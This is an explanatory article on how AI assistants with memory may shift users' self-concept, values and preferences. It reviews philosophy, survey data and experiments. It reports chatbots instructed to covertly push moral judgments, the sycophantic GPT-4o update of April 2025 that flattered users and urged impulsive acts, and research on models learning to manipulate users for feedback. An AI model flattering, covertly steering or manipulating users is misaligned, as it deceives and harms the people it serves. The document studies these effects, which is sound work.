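# Ethics of AI systems that shape users' identities and values over time

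## What it means for an AI system to change who someone is

AI assistants and companions are chatbots that hold open-ended conversations, and many now keep information about a user from one conversation to the next. People bring them decisions about work, money, health and love. Over months, these conversations can also change how users see themselves or what they care about. The ethics of this influence draws on an older philosophical literature about which desires and values are a person's own, and on a psychological literature about how to measure them.

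An invented but ordinary case illustrates how an AI system might change who someone is. Ruth, 41, teaches geography at a secondary school. In January she starts using an assistant to write worksheets. One evening, after a bad inspection, she types a long complaint about the head teacher and adds that she sometimes thinks of going freelance. The assistant's memory stores a note that she values independence and feels held back at work. The note then affects replies on other subjects. When she asks about a timetable clash, the assistant remarks on how much she needs control over her own time, and when she asks about her mother's care, it praises her for setting boundaries. Ruth finds this perceptive. She begins to describe herself in the same words, first in the chats and then to her husband. By September she has handed in her notice and tells friends that she was never really a teacher. Nobody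 at the company that runs the assistant wanted her to leave teaching, and she may well be better off.

Real people also report trust in AI like hers. In the survey behind *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, one respondent wrote of trusting AI because it was "completely aware of who I am".

### Five things that can change

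Several different things happened to Ruth between January and September.

| | January | September |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Leaving would cost her the pension she has built up | The pension she has built up stays hers |
| Preference | Likes a full staff room at lunch | Would rather work alone at home |
| Value | Puts care for the people around her well ahead of independence | Gives the two almost equal weight, in family matters as well as at work |
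| Self-concept | Thinks of herself as cautious | Thinks of herself as a risk-taker |
| Identification | Teaching is part of who she is, and the wish to quit is a symptom of tiredness | The wish to quit is her own, and the pull of the classroom is a habit |

A belief is a view about how things are. Ruth's new belief about pensions is true, and she could easily check it. A preference ranks some options above others, often within one narrow domain. A value is a general and lasting view of what matters. It guides choices across situations, so a change in it also affects choices the conversations never covered. Self-concept is what a person believes about their own traits, and psychologists usually measure it by questionnaire. Since it consists of beliefs, it can be wrong. For example, Ruth may call herself a risk-taker and still insure everything she owns. Identification means taking a desire,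 value, role or group as part of who one is, which goes beyond having or noticing it.

Any of these can change without the others. Ruth could have learned the truth about her pension and stayed. Or she could have decided that she was bolder than she had thought and become a bolder teacher.

The review *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) covers 102 papers on human-computer interaction and sorts their ideas of the self into six overlapping groups. The most common idea, found in 59 papers, is that the self is a set of psychological needs and capabilities, such as a person's confidence in what they can do. Thirty papers treat the self as a life story. The review gives the example of an applicant who had help from AI with an application essay and complains that the result "does not sound like me". The essay may sound too confident, link past events into a career story that the applicant does not recognise,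 or emphasise prestigious achievements over experiences that mattered more. In each case the applicant has not changed yet, because they have noticed the mismatch and object to it. They would begin to change if they sent the essay, won the place and started telling the story as their own.

### Identification and practical identity

The standard account of identification comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be rid of, a first-order desire. When someone wants a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

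Frankfurt describes two addicts with the same physical craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain, but he takes the drug anyway. On Frankfurt's account, he has identified with the desire to abstain and withdrawn from the craving, so he can say with some truth that a force other than his own made him take the drug. The willing addict is glad of his craving, and if it began to fade, he would do what he could to bring it back. Both men take the drug, and an observer who recorded only their behaviour, or only the strength of their cravings, would find no difference between them.

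In January, Ruth resembles the unwilling addict. On bad evenings she wants to quit her job, but she wishes she didn't want to. In September she has the same desire, perhaps no stronger, and she endorses it. A count of how often she mentioned freelance work might be the same in both months.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, and asked why it should represent the person any more than an addict's craving does. Frankfurt later answered that, roughly, a person identifies with a desire when they endorse it wholeheartedly, without reservation or any felt need to reconsider. This partly answers Watson's objection, but it ignores how the person came to have the desire. A pill that made an unwilling addict love his addiction would turn him into a willing addict, and nothing about the way his desires now fit together would show that a pill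 had caused the change.

Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) explains identity through descriptions, whereas Frankfurt explains it through desires. Korsgaard defines a practical identity as a description under which a person values themselves and finds their life worth living and their actions worth doing. Being a parent, a Catholic, a member of a profession or somebody's friend can be a practical identity. Such a description carries obligations. As a teacher, Ruth has to finish her marking by Friday and attend parents' evening, and if she didn't, she would feel that she had let herself down as well as the school. Many true descriptions of a person are not practical identities. Ruth is tall, for example, but has never valued herself for it.

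Once Ruth stops valuing herself as a teacher, her marking no longer gives her a reason to act, though there is as much of it as before. Influence on practical identity therefore reaches further than advice, because it changes which considerations count rather than adding or correcting one. Korsgaard also holds that most practical identities are contingent, and that people take them up and shed them in ordinary life. So the fact that Ruth has shed one does not by itself settle whether anybody wronged her.

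### Values as relative priorities

Much psychological research on values uses a theory that Shalom Schwartz set out in 1992 with data from 20 countries. Schwartz treats values as desirable goals that apply across situations and serve as standards for judging actions and people. Nearly everyone gives nearly all of these values some importance, but people rank them differently, and a person's ranking can change over time.

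The 1992 theory has ten values:

- self-direction: independent thought and choice
- stimulation: novelty and challenge
- hedonism: pleasure
- achievement: success by the standards of one's society
- power: status, and control over people and resources
- security: safety and stability
- conformity: restraint of impulses that would upset others
- tradition: respect for inherited customs
- benevolence: the welfare of people close to one
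- universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature

The order matters because Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with universalism leading back to self-direction. Neighbouring values serve compatible aims, while those on opposite sides conflict because acting on one tends to come at the expense of the other. For example, a person who pursues power over colleagues will often have to neglect somebody's welfare.

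A common instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, avoids asking people to rate abstract words. It describes a person in a sentence or two, for instance a woman who thinks it important to make her own decisions, and asks the respondent how much like them this person is, on a six-point scale. Several portraits stand for each value, and their average is the raw score. Some respondents find every portrait rather like themselves, so the researcher corrects for this by subtracting the respondent's own average over the whole questionnaire:

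value priority = average for that value − average over all portraits

Suppose that in January Ruth averages 5.2 on benevolence, 4.5 on self-direction and 4.2 overall. Subtracting the overall average gives her priorities, +1.0 for benevolence and +0.3 for self-direction. In September she again averages 5.2 on benevolence, but 5.1 on self-direction and 4.5 overall, so her priorities are +0.7 and +0.6. Her priority for benevolence has fallen although she rates it the same as before. Corrected scores average zero, so one value can rise only if another falls. A finding that a chatbot made its users "less benevolent" may therefore reflect only a rise in another value.

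A values questionnaire given once measures a person's priorities only at that moment. Experiments that give chatbot users questionnaires about their values or self-concept have to repeat the questions months later to learn whether a shift lasts. The scores also don't show whether people identify with the values they report. Someone could get the same score for self-direction whether she embraced her independence or regretted it.

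### Memory, personalisation and persona

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that people use for information, writing, planning and other tasks. An AI companion is a chatbot that serves as a friend, partner or confidant, whether a company built it for that purpose or a user treats it that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines companions more narrowly, by their emotionally engaging design. It also cites research in which people slid into relationships with ordinary AI systems while using them for work. Newsday described the same pattern among Americans who confide in assistants that companies sell mainly as productivity tools. Ruth, who initially wanted help with worksheets, also fits this pattern.

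Her assistant's influence was cumulative because the assistant had persistent memory, which is stored information about a user that shapes later replies. The underlying model does not have to change. Software keeps notes about the user, or a searchable store of past chats, and adds the relevant parts to the text the model processes when it answers a new question.

Much of the choice of what ChatGPT stores has passed from the user to the software. IT之家's *OpenAI升级ChatGPT记忆系统* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes how this happened. OpenAI launched the feature in April 2024 as "saved memories", which relied on users asking ChatGPT to remember something. A year later the company added Dreaming, a background process that selects information relevant to the user from the chat history. In June 2026 OpenAI made an improved version of Dreaming the foundation of the system, aiming to carry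 useful context forward, respect the user's preferences and limits, and revise memories over time. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that paying subscribers in the United States got it first, with free users due to follow within weeks. *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the gain as larger for free users. Google and Anthropic had added memory of past conversations to Gemini and Claude during 2025. With this kind of memory, a line such as "values independence" can enter Ruth's record without her dictating it, and can later change without her knowledge unless she checks.

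Personalisation covers any adjustment of replies to a particular user, whether it comes from memory or from settings the user chooses. Among people the Imagining the Digital Future Center counts as companion users, 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality.

A persona is the consistent manner and character of a chatbot's replies across conversations. Developers usually set it through training and standing instructions, but on Character.AI, a role-play platform, users write the personas themselves. They had created 18 million by 2025, according to *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026). Ma and colleagues analysed 22,374 discussions from the platform's Reddit forum and found that users played a role of their own while also shaping the character opposite. "Identity" in their study means such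 a role. Someone who plays a pirate for an evening has not identified with piracy, though a role can lead to identification if the player carries part of it back into ordinary life.

### How many people use AI in this way

Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

Estimates of companion use vary widely, mainly because the definitions do. The Imagining the Digital Future Center puts companion users at 27% of American adults who are online. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, base this figure on YouGov interviews with 4,268 online adults in May 2026. They counted anyone who had used AI for an emotional or social purpose, including amusement. About a fifth of these users, or roughly 5% of online adults, had turned to AI when lonely. That is close to what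 Pew Research Center found when it surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. In its report *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 4% report using chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots.

The figures for younger people are higher. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that about half used companions regularly. Bengio and colleagues put the number of users of some companion apps in the tens of millions worldwide.

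Fewer surveys ask about the self. In the Elon survey, about one in five companion users had used AI to explore their identity and sense of self-worth, and 64% felt they could be their real self with it. About 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, which researchers call sycophancy. Rainie and Anderson found that 22% of language-model users had felt manipulated. None of these answers establishes that anyone changed, and Ruth, who found her assistant perceptive, would probably not have been among the 22%. Bengio and colleagues note that little research has followed users over long periods and that independent researchers have little access to records of real conversations.

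Ruth's story leaves three questions open for anyone who has to judge this kind of influence or design a system that exerts it. The first is whether an assistant with a memory raises any distinct concern, since people have always changed in the company of friends, teachers and advertisers. The second is where the line falls between informing a decision and aiming to change a person. An assistant could have informed Ruth's decision by giving her the pension rules, the going rate for freelance work and the best reasons for staying, whatever she then decided or became. A developer could instead have aimed to change her by favoring replies that led users like her to see themselves as independent spirits. Ruth's case fits neither description neatly, since nobody chose the replies for their effect on her. The third question is whether developers should avoid aiming to change who their users are,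 even when a user asks for help in becoming somebody else.

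## Measuring whether conversations change users

Ruth's story does not establish that her assistant changed her. She had thought of going freelance before the assistant ever remarked on her independence, the inspection had gone badly, and some teachers leave in their forties anyway. To know what the assistant contributed, one would have to compare Ruth in September with how she would have been had she never used it, which nobody can observe. Researchers instead assign people at random to different conversations, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start, and measure everyone before and after. If the groups then change by different amounts, the conversations are the likely cause.

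The meaning of a study's result depends on how the researchers set up the comparison. A questionnaire may cover traits, values, preferences or judgments about particular cases. Instead of having the conversation under test, the control group may chat about an unrelated subject, such as cats, or read a text on the same topic, and these make different comparisons. The follow-up interval also matters, because an effect that is clear after one minute may be gone after an hour.

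Researchers often report the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On a six-point values questionnaire where scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, a d of 0.5 is a difference of 0.4 points between the averages.

### Self-concept after one conversation

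Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, tested whether users come to describe themselves more like the chatbot they talk to. They analysed data from 92 American adults, whose average age was 39. Each participant rated how well 20 traits described them, on sliders from 0 to 100, then chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes and rated the same traits again. Half picked topics from a list of personal questions, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half picked from a list of impersonal questions, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

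The researchers left GPT-4o's manner at its default. To get a profile of it, they had the model complete the same 20-trait scale 100 times and averaged the answers. Whether a model has a personality is open to dispute, but the experiment needs only a consistent impression, and the participants' average ratings of the chatbot matched the model's own answers closely. The measure of closeness between a person and the model is the sum of the gaps on all the traits:

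distance = |s₁ − a₁| + |s₂ − a₂| + … + |s₂₀ − a₂₀|

Here, s is the person's self-rating on a trait, a is the model's self-rating, and the slider runs from 0 to 1. Among people who discussed personal topics, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83 (d = 0.22). Among the others, it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was significant.

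The personal group moved about 1.8 points closer to the model per trait on a 100-point slider, and the impersonal group moved about 0.8. Across all 92 people, ratings shifted by nearly 8 points per trait, in either direction, between the two sittings. Movement toward the model was therefore a small part of the change in how people described themselves.

Participants who had longer conversations tended to show more alignment, although the correlation was modest (0.245, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They could stop after five minutes if they had taken ten turns, so people who were enjoying themselves may have both stayed longer and changed more. Li and colleagues found that those who aligned more reported more enjoyment, and they do not claim that length caused the alignment. Of the 46 people in the personal group, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Only 13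 of the 1,919 turns mentioned one of the traits in question, so GPT-4o, unlike Ruth's assistant, did not produce the shift mainly by telling people what they were like.

Members of the personal group also became more alike. The average distance between any two of them fell from 5.32 to 5.07 (d = 0.31), as expected if everyone moves toward the same point. The test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats the 1,035 pairs as independent observations, although they are all drawn from the same 46 people.

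Participants rated themselves right after the chat and never again, and Li and colleagues describe the change as a short-term state. The study also tested only one chatbot personality and had no group without a chatbot. An assistant's default manner is mostly warm and capable, so a pleasant talk about their own lives might have brought participants closer to it simply by making them think better of themselves. An experiment with a gloomy or abrasive chatbot could distinguish this effect from users taking on the chatbot's personality.

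### Value priorities under a neutral prompt

People can change how they describe their traits without changing what they care about. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) looked for changes in values among 200 American adults, with a control group that met the AI but did not talk to it. Each participant gave written advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, the poster could take a better-paid job in another city or stay where they and their partner liked living. In another, a 23-year-old who did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability had signed a tenancy two hours away. All three dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to other people.

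Everyone handled the first and third dilemmas without AI. For the second, 150 participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner", named no values in the prompt and forbade any recommendation. The other 50 participants read a fixed text of about 350 words, which the researchers had synthesised from the three models' output. After writing their advice on each dilemma, participants filled in a values questionnaire.

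Had they answered the same questions three times in half an hour, many would have remembered and repeated their answers. The researchers avoided this by splitting the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 57 portraits covering 19 narrow values, into three sets of 19. Each participant saw each set once, in varying order. In a trial with 100 other people, scores from a single set correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with scores from the whole questionnaire, at least for the four broad groups into which Schwartz's values fall:

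- openness to change, which here covers self-direction, stimulation and hedonism
- self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power
- conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition
- self-transcendence, which covers benevolence and universalism

After subtracting each person's overall average, the researchers combined the four scores into one:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

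The multipliers are the numbers of portraits in each group, and a score of zero means equal weight on personal and social values. All the groups of participants started slightly on the social side. After the second dilemma, personal focus had risen more among those who chatted than among those who read. The difference was 0.43 points with ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.37).

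The shift came from higher self-enhancement scores. Self-transcendence fell in the corrected scores but hardly changed in the raw ones, because participants had begun to rate the portraits higher overall. The correction produced this fall, as it did for Ruth's benevolence, and the raw data do not suggest that people cared less about others.

By the end of the third dilemma, which took participants about six minutes, the differences between the chat groups and the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was significant. The chat groups had fallen back by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the reading group had risen by 0.11, so roughly a third of the gap closed because the control group moved. Without a control group, the researchers would have seen the chat groups return only partway and might have concluded that some of the effect had lasted.

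The comparison leaves the cause of the shift uncertain. The median participant in the chat groups spent 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma than the median participant in the reading group, and the extra time for thought may have mattered. The fixed text also restated only considerations from the original post, while a live model could raise new ones. Rahman and colleagues can therefore attribute the shift to the conversation as a whole, but not to the back-and-forth in particular. A role for interaction is plausible, because in earlier work they cite, a deliberately biased writing assistant moved attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text.

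A satisfaction survey would have missed the shift, because participants' ratings of the AI on qualities such as likeability, intelligence and trust did not predict whose values had shifted. A company that only checked whether its users were becoming more alike would probably have missed it too. Although the chat groups moved in the same direction, the researchers found no sign that people's rankings of values, or their advice, became more similar. This need not conflict with the growing likeness that Li and colleagues reported, since people's values can all shift in the same direction without converging on the same point.

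### Moral judgments under a deliberate push

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to change people. The models in the two experiments above had no such instructions. The study analysed data from 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each saw eight scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants rated each scene from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral) and then talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud while it answered in text.

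For four of the scenes, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot was told to bring up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer. If the rating was below 5, it was told to stress harm and neglected duties. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It was told never to reveal which way it was pushing. After each of the other four scenes, participants chatted with a second bot about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. They rated every scene again right after the chat, and 47 of them did so again 14 to 16 days later.

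Only 26 of those 47 had rated any of the contested scenes below 5 and so were pushed in both directions. Their average ratings were as follows.

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push toward leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Push toward strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47, the push toward leniency lowered the average rating from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. These raw means are a better guide than the paper's effect sizes, which reach 2.27 for strictness at two weeks (the abstract has 2.07). There are several ways to calculate d for repeated ratings, and dividing the change in strictness by the average spread of the two sets of ratings gives about 0.95, which is still large.

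The rule that set the direction of the push creates a harder problem. Suppose a participant's settled view of the manager is a 6, but she arrives irritable and presses 8. When she rates the scene again, she will probably land nearer 6 even if nobody has talked to her, an effect called regression to the mean. Because the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, it always pushed them in the direction they would tend to move anyway. The flat line for unrelated conversations doesn't rule this out, because it averages high and low ratings together, so a fall in the high ratings can cancel a rise in the low ones.

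Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the control scenes into those participants had first rated above 5 and those they had first rated below 5. Just after the conversations, the ratings under pressure had moved but the matching control ratings had not, which is good evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect in both directions.

The evidence at two weeks is weaker. By then the high control ratings had also fallen significantly, and the low ones had risen somewhat, though not significantly. Teng and colleagues conclude that persuasion persisted independently of regression, because the ratings under pressure held steady over the two weeks. But the control ratings had moved in the same direction by then, narrowing the gap, so some of the change at two weeks would probably have happened without the pressure. To show a lasting effect, the researchers would need to compare the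 whole change from the first rating to the last with the same change in matching controls. Their check covers only the two periods separately, from before the pressure to just after it and from then to two weeks later.

The experiment had no control group that spent five minutes discussing a contested scene with a neutral partner, so it cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's persuasion from the effect of thinking the scene over. The chatbot also had only a weak and inconsistent effect on participants' ratings of how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. The paper's title refers to moral values, but changing one's verdict on a manager's nepotism is a much narrower change than adopting a new value.

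Another experiment avoids the regression problem by randomly assigning the direction of influence. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, then discussed all 20 a week later with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot reasoned either from deontology, which holds that certain rules bind whatever the consequences, or from utilitarianism, which looks for the best overall outcome. Two weeks after the discussion, participants judged the dilemmas alone again. The researchers used the pattern of answers to estimate separate scores for deontological and utilitarian inclinations, and the two groups had started with similar scores on both.

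Each group moved toward its chatbot's principles while its other score did not change, so each served as a control for the other. Immediately after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and by 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Deontological inclination had partly fallen back but remained above its starting level, while utilitarian inclination showed no significant decline. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that such shifts extended to how people evaluated social and political policies. Their results make the claim of a two-week effect more credible than it would be from Teng and colleagues' data alone.

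### Preferences after four weeks of daily use

Ruth talked to her assistant for months, so a single session is a poor approximation of her experience. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments, a 28-day trial run with OpenAI, alongside several shorter studies. Participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a kind of topic (daily personal prompts, daily impersonal prompts, or whatever they liked) and a mode (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice).

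At the start and end of the study, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could select a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference, and could select more than one. The researchers merged the two human options into one.

| Assigned topic | Chose a chatbot, start → end | Chose a human, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
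| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Adjusted for people's starting preferences, the odds of choosing a chatbot at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the impersonal group, and a little over twice as high in the open group. The open group is the closest to ordinary use, since nobody told its members to talk about themselves. Only the personal group had a significantly larger drop in choosing a human than the impersonal group did. People could select several options, so some may have added a chatbot to their confidants without giving up anyone.

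The impersonal group shows that a month of using ChatGPT was not enough to shift this preference, and that the content of the conversations mattered. But every group in the trial used AI, so it cannot show how people's preferences would have changed over the same month without it. Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which they randomly assigned 944 people to describe an emotional experience for five minutes to either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared even among people who had initially asked for a human.

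Dropout is a more serious problem for the trial. The researchers analysed 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and excluded most of the rest for missing tasks or surveys or for using the chatbot too little. People who keep up daily conversations about their private lives may differ from people who keep up daily conversations about trivia, and the starting figures suggest that they did. Before the month began, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen a chatbot, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal group. If the groups were of roughly equal size, random assignment would very rarely produce a gap that wide. Adjusting for the starting preference corrects for that difference but not for others that may have come with it.

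The trial's final survey also took place on day 28, when daily use ended, so it measured the effect of a month's exposure but not whether the preference lasted after participants stopped. The survey recorded whom people said they would confide in, which may differ from what they do when something goes wrong.

Shi and colleagues also looked for behaviour in the conversations that correlated with the change. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer a chatbot at the end, even after adjustment for topic and starting preference. But the researchers did not assign the amount of validation. Someone who brings more troubles to a chatbot will receive more validation and may already be starting to rely on the chatbot.

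### Directed and undirected influence

Teng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues told their chatbots which way to move people, and the other researchers did not. The undirected conversations still had effects, and in the experiment on value priorities those effects all ran in the same direction, across models from three companies. Forbidding a model to recommend anything evidently does not make the effects of its conversations neutral. Whether an effect that nobody chose can count as an aim is a separate question.

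Teng and colleagues found no change after neutral conversations, while Rahman and colleagues found a clear one. The results are compatible because the studies used "neutral" differently. In Teng and colleagues' Hong Kong study, the neutral chatbot talked about pets and did not discuss the moral scene. The American models in Rahman and colleagues' study discussed the dilemma itself, choosing which considerations to raise and how long to spend on each, but gave no verdict. The second kind of neutrality is the relevant one for designers, because an assistant that helps people with decisions must choose what to mention.

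Directed chatbots seem to shift users more than undirected ones. The shifts that Lyu and colleagues measured straight after the conversations were about twice as large, in standard deviations, as those that Rahman and colleagues measured. But participants in the Lyu study worked through 20 dilemmas with the chatbot, while the American participants in the Rahman study discussed only one, and scores for moral inclination are not directly comparable with scores for value priorities. Reliably measuring the difference would require an experiment in which users of directed and undirected chatbots did the same task and answered the same questionnaire.

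### Lasting and passing effects

These experiments don't establish that directed influence lasts for weeks and undirected influence for minutes, because they also differed in how far participants could rely on memory. In both experiments with a two-week follow-up, participants judged the same cases they had discussed with the chatbot. Someone who remembers deciding that the manager wasn't so bad may give the same verdict again out of consistency, without any wider change in outlook. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and new portraits each time, so participants couldn't simply repeat an earlier answer. Their test was harder to pass and came closer to measuring values, since the word "value" implies something that carries over to new situations.

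Older research shows that value priorities can stay shifted for longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise from 2014 that was designed to strengthen benevolence and still had detectable effects after four weeks. Exercises like this ask people to work through reasons for a specific value. A chatbot might achieve the same by having users argue themselves into a value, but nobody tried this in these experiments.

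A temporary shift in priorities can also have permanent results, because people often consult an assistant while they are making a decision. If Ruth talks about her future with an assistant every evening, each conversation might shift her priorities briefly, even if the effect is gone by morning. She could still send a resignation letter within ten minutes of a conversation, and that decision would remain after the shift had faded.

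No one has yet established whether such shifts accumulate over repeated conversations. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who discussed personal topics began about 21 points away from GPT-4o on the average trait and moved 1.8 points closer in one session. At that rate, their self-descriptions would match the model's after twelve conversations, which is implausible. Either the effect weakens with repetition or much of it wears off between sessions, and researchers cannot tell which from a single session.

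Memory might change the answer, but none of the experiments described so far varied it. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a design that does. Participants seek relationship advice on five consecutive days from a chatbot that is randomly assigned to keep nothing between sessions, receive summaries of all earlier sessions, or receive a summary of a questionnaire the participant filled in at the start. If people changed as much in the questionnaire group as in the group with accumulated memory, the cause would be that the chatbot knew about them at all, and the build-up of notes across sessions would matter less.

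### From a changed score to a changed identity

These studies do not show that conversations with AI change what people identify with over years. The longest covered four weeks, whereas Ruth's change took more than half a year. They measured self-concept, value priorities, moral verdicts and a preference about confidants, but not whether participants identified with what they reported. For example, a participant who selected "chatbot" on day 28 may have wished she had a friend to call instead.

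The tasks also had little bearing on participants' practical identities. Participants advised strangers from Reddit, judged invented wrongdoers or followed a daily prompt for pay. No participant's job or marriage depended on the answer, and none had to keep acting on it. Effects might be stronger when people discuss their own dilemmas, because they would disclose more and return to the subject more often. The effects might also be weaker, because people have more settled views about their own lives and have family and colleagues who contradict the chatbot.

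Long studies face problems that short experiments avoid. Values shift over years even in people who never use AI, so researchers need a comparison group to interpret any change, but they can hardly assign people to spend a decade without chatbots. People who choose to confide in an AI also differ from those who don't, and records of real use, such as field data from Claude conversations, lack the random assignment needed to separate those differences from the AI's effects. To learn whether an assistant had changed someone like Ruth in this deeper sense, researchers would have to ask her repeatedly whether she endorsed the person her scores described, and ask the same of similar teachers who had no such assistant. Ruth's assistant would also change during the study, since its provider would replace the underlying model many times over several years. Newer systems have long since overtaken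 GPT-4o, the 2024 model that Li, Lyu and Shi and their colleagues all used.

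## How training and memory can push users' values without anyone intending it

Unlike some of the chatbots in these experiments, Ruth's assistant had no instructions to move people in a chosen direction, but it could still have come to favour replies that moved her toward independence. Developers train assistants partly on people's approval, and people often approve of replies that confirm how they see themselves at that moment. An assistant with a memory can then carry that view of them into conversations months later.

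### From ratings to replies

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then to imitate examples of good answers. After that, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the scores combine several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

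Much of the information about what people like comes from comparisons. Raters read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the preference model, which gives every reply a score. A common formula ties the gap between two scores to the share of raters who would choose one reply over the other:

share preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

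Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of 0.5 means that about 62% prefer A. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when developers train an assistant on such scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the idealised case, training reweights every reply according to its score:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

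Here β is how strongly training favors high scores, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose a model responds to complaints like Ruth's by affirming that the user has outgrown the job 40% of the time, and by asking whether the bad inspection might be colouring her view the other 60%. If 62% of raters prefer the affirming reply, training with β = 1 raises its frequency from 40% to 52%. Training with β = 4 raises it to 83%, well above the share of raters who preferred it.

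Shapira and colleagues proved that training makes any feature of a reply more common if it goes with high scores, meaning that it has a positive covariance with e^(β × score). They apply the result to agreement with a user's false beliefs, but it holds equally for praise of a user's self-image. Training makes agreement rarer when raters prefer correction. If the original model almost never affirms a certain kind of claim, training has little to amplify.

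Agreeing with users can influence them, even though it seems to leave them where they were. On the evening after the inspection, Ruth wanted both to leave teaching and to stay, so a reply that affirmed her complaint would side with one of those desires. Her rating of that reply would reflect how she felt that evening.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how this went wrong in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, which it began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a new training signal. It believes that the changes together weakened its main training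 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

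This is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer about a model's effect. It is weaker evidence about the role of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment.

### When changing the user raises the reward

In the GPT-4o case, training favoured replies that pleased users as they were. Training can also favour replies that make users easier to please later. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by repeatedly training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another model.

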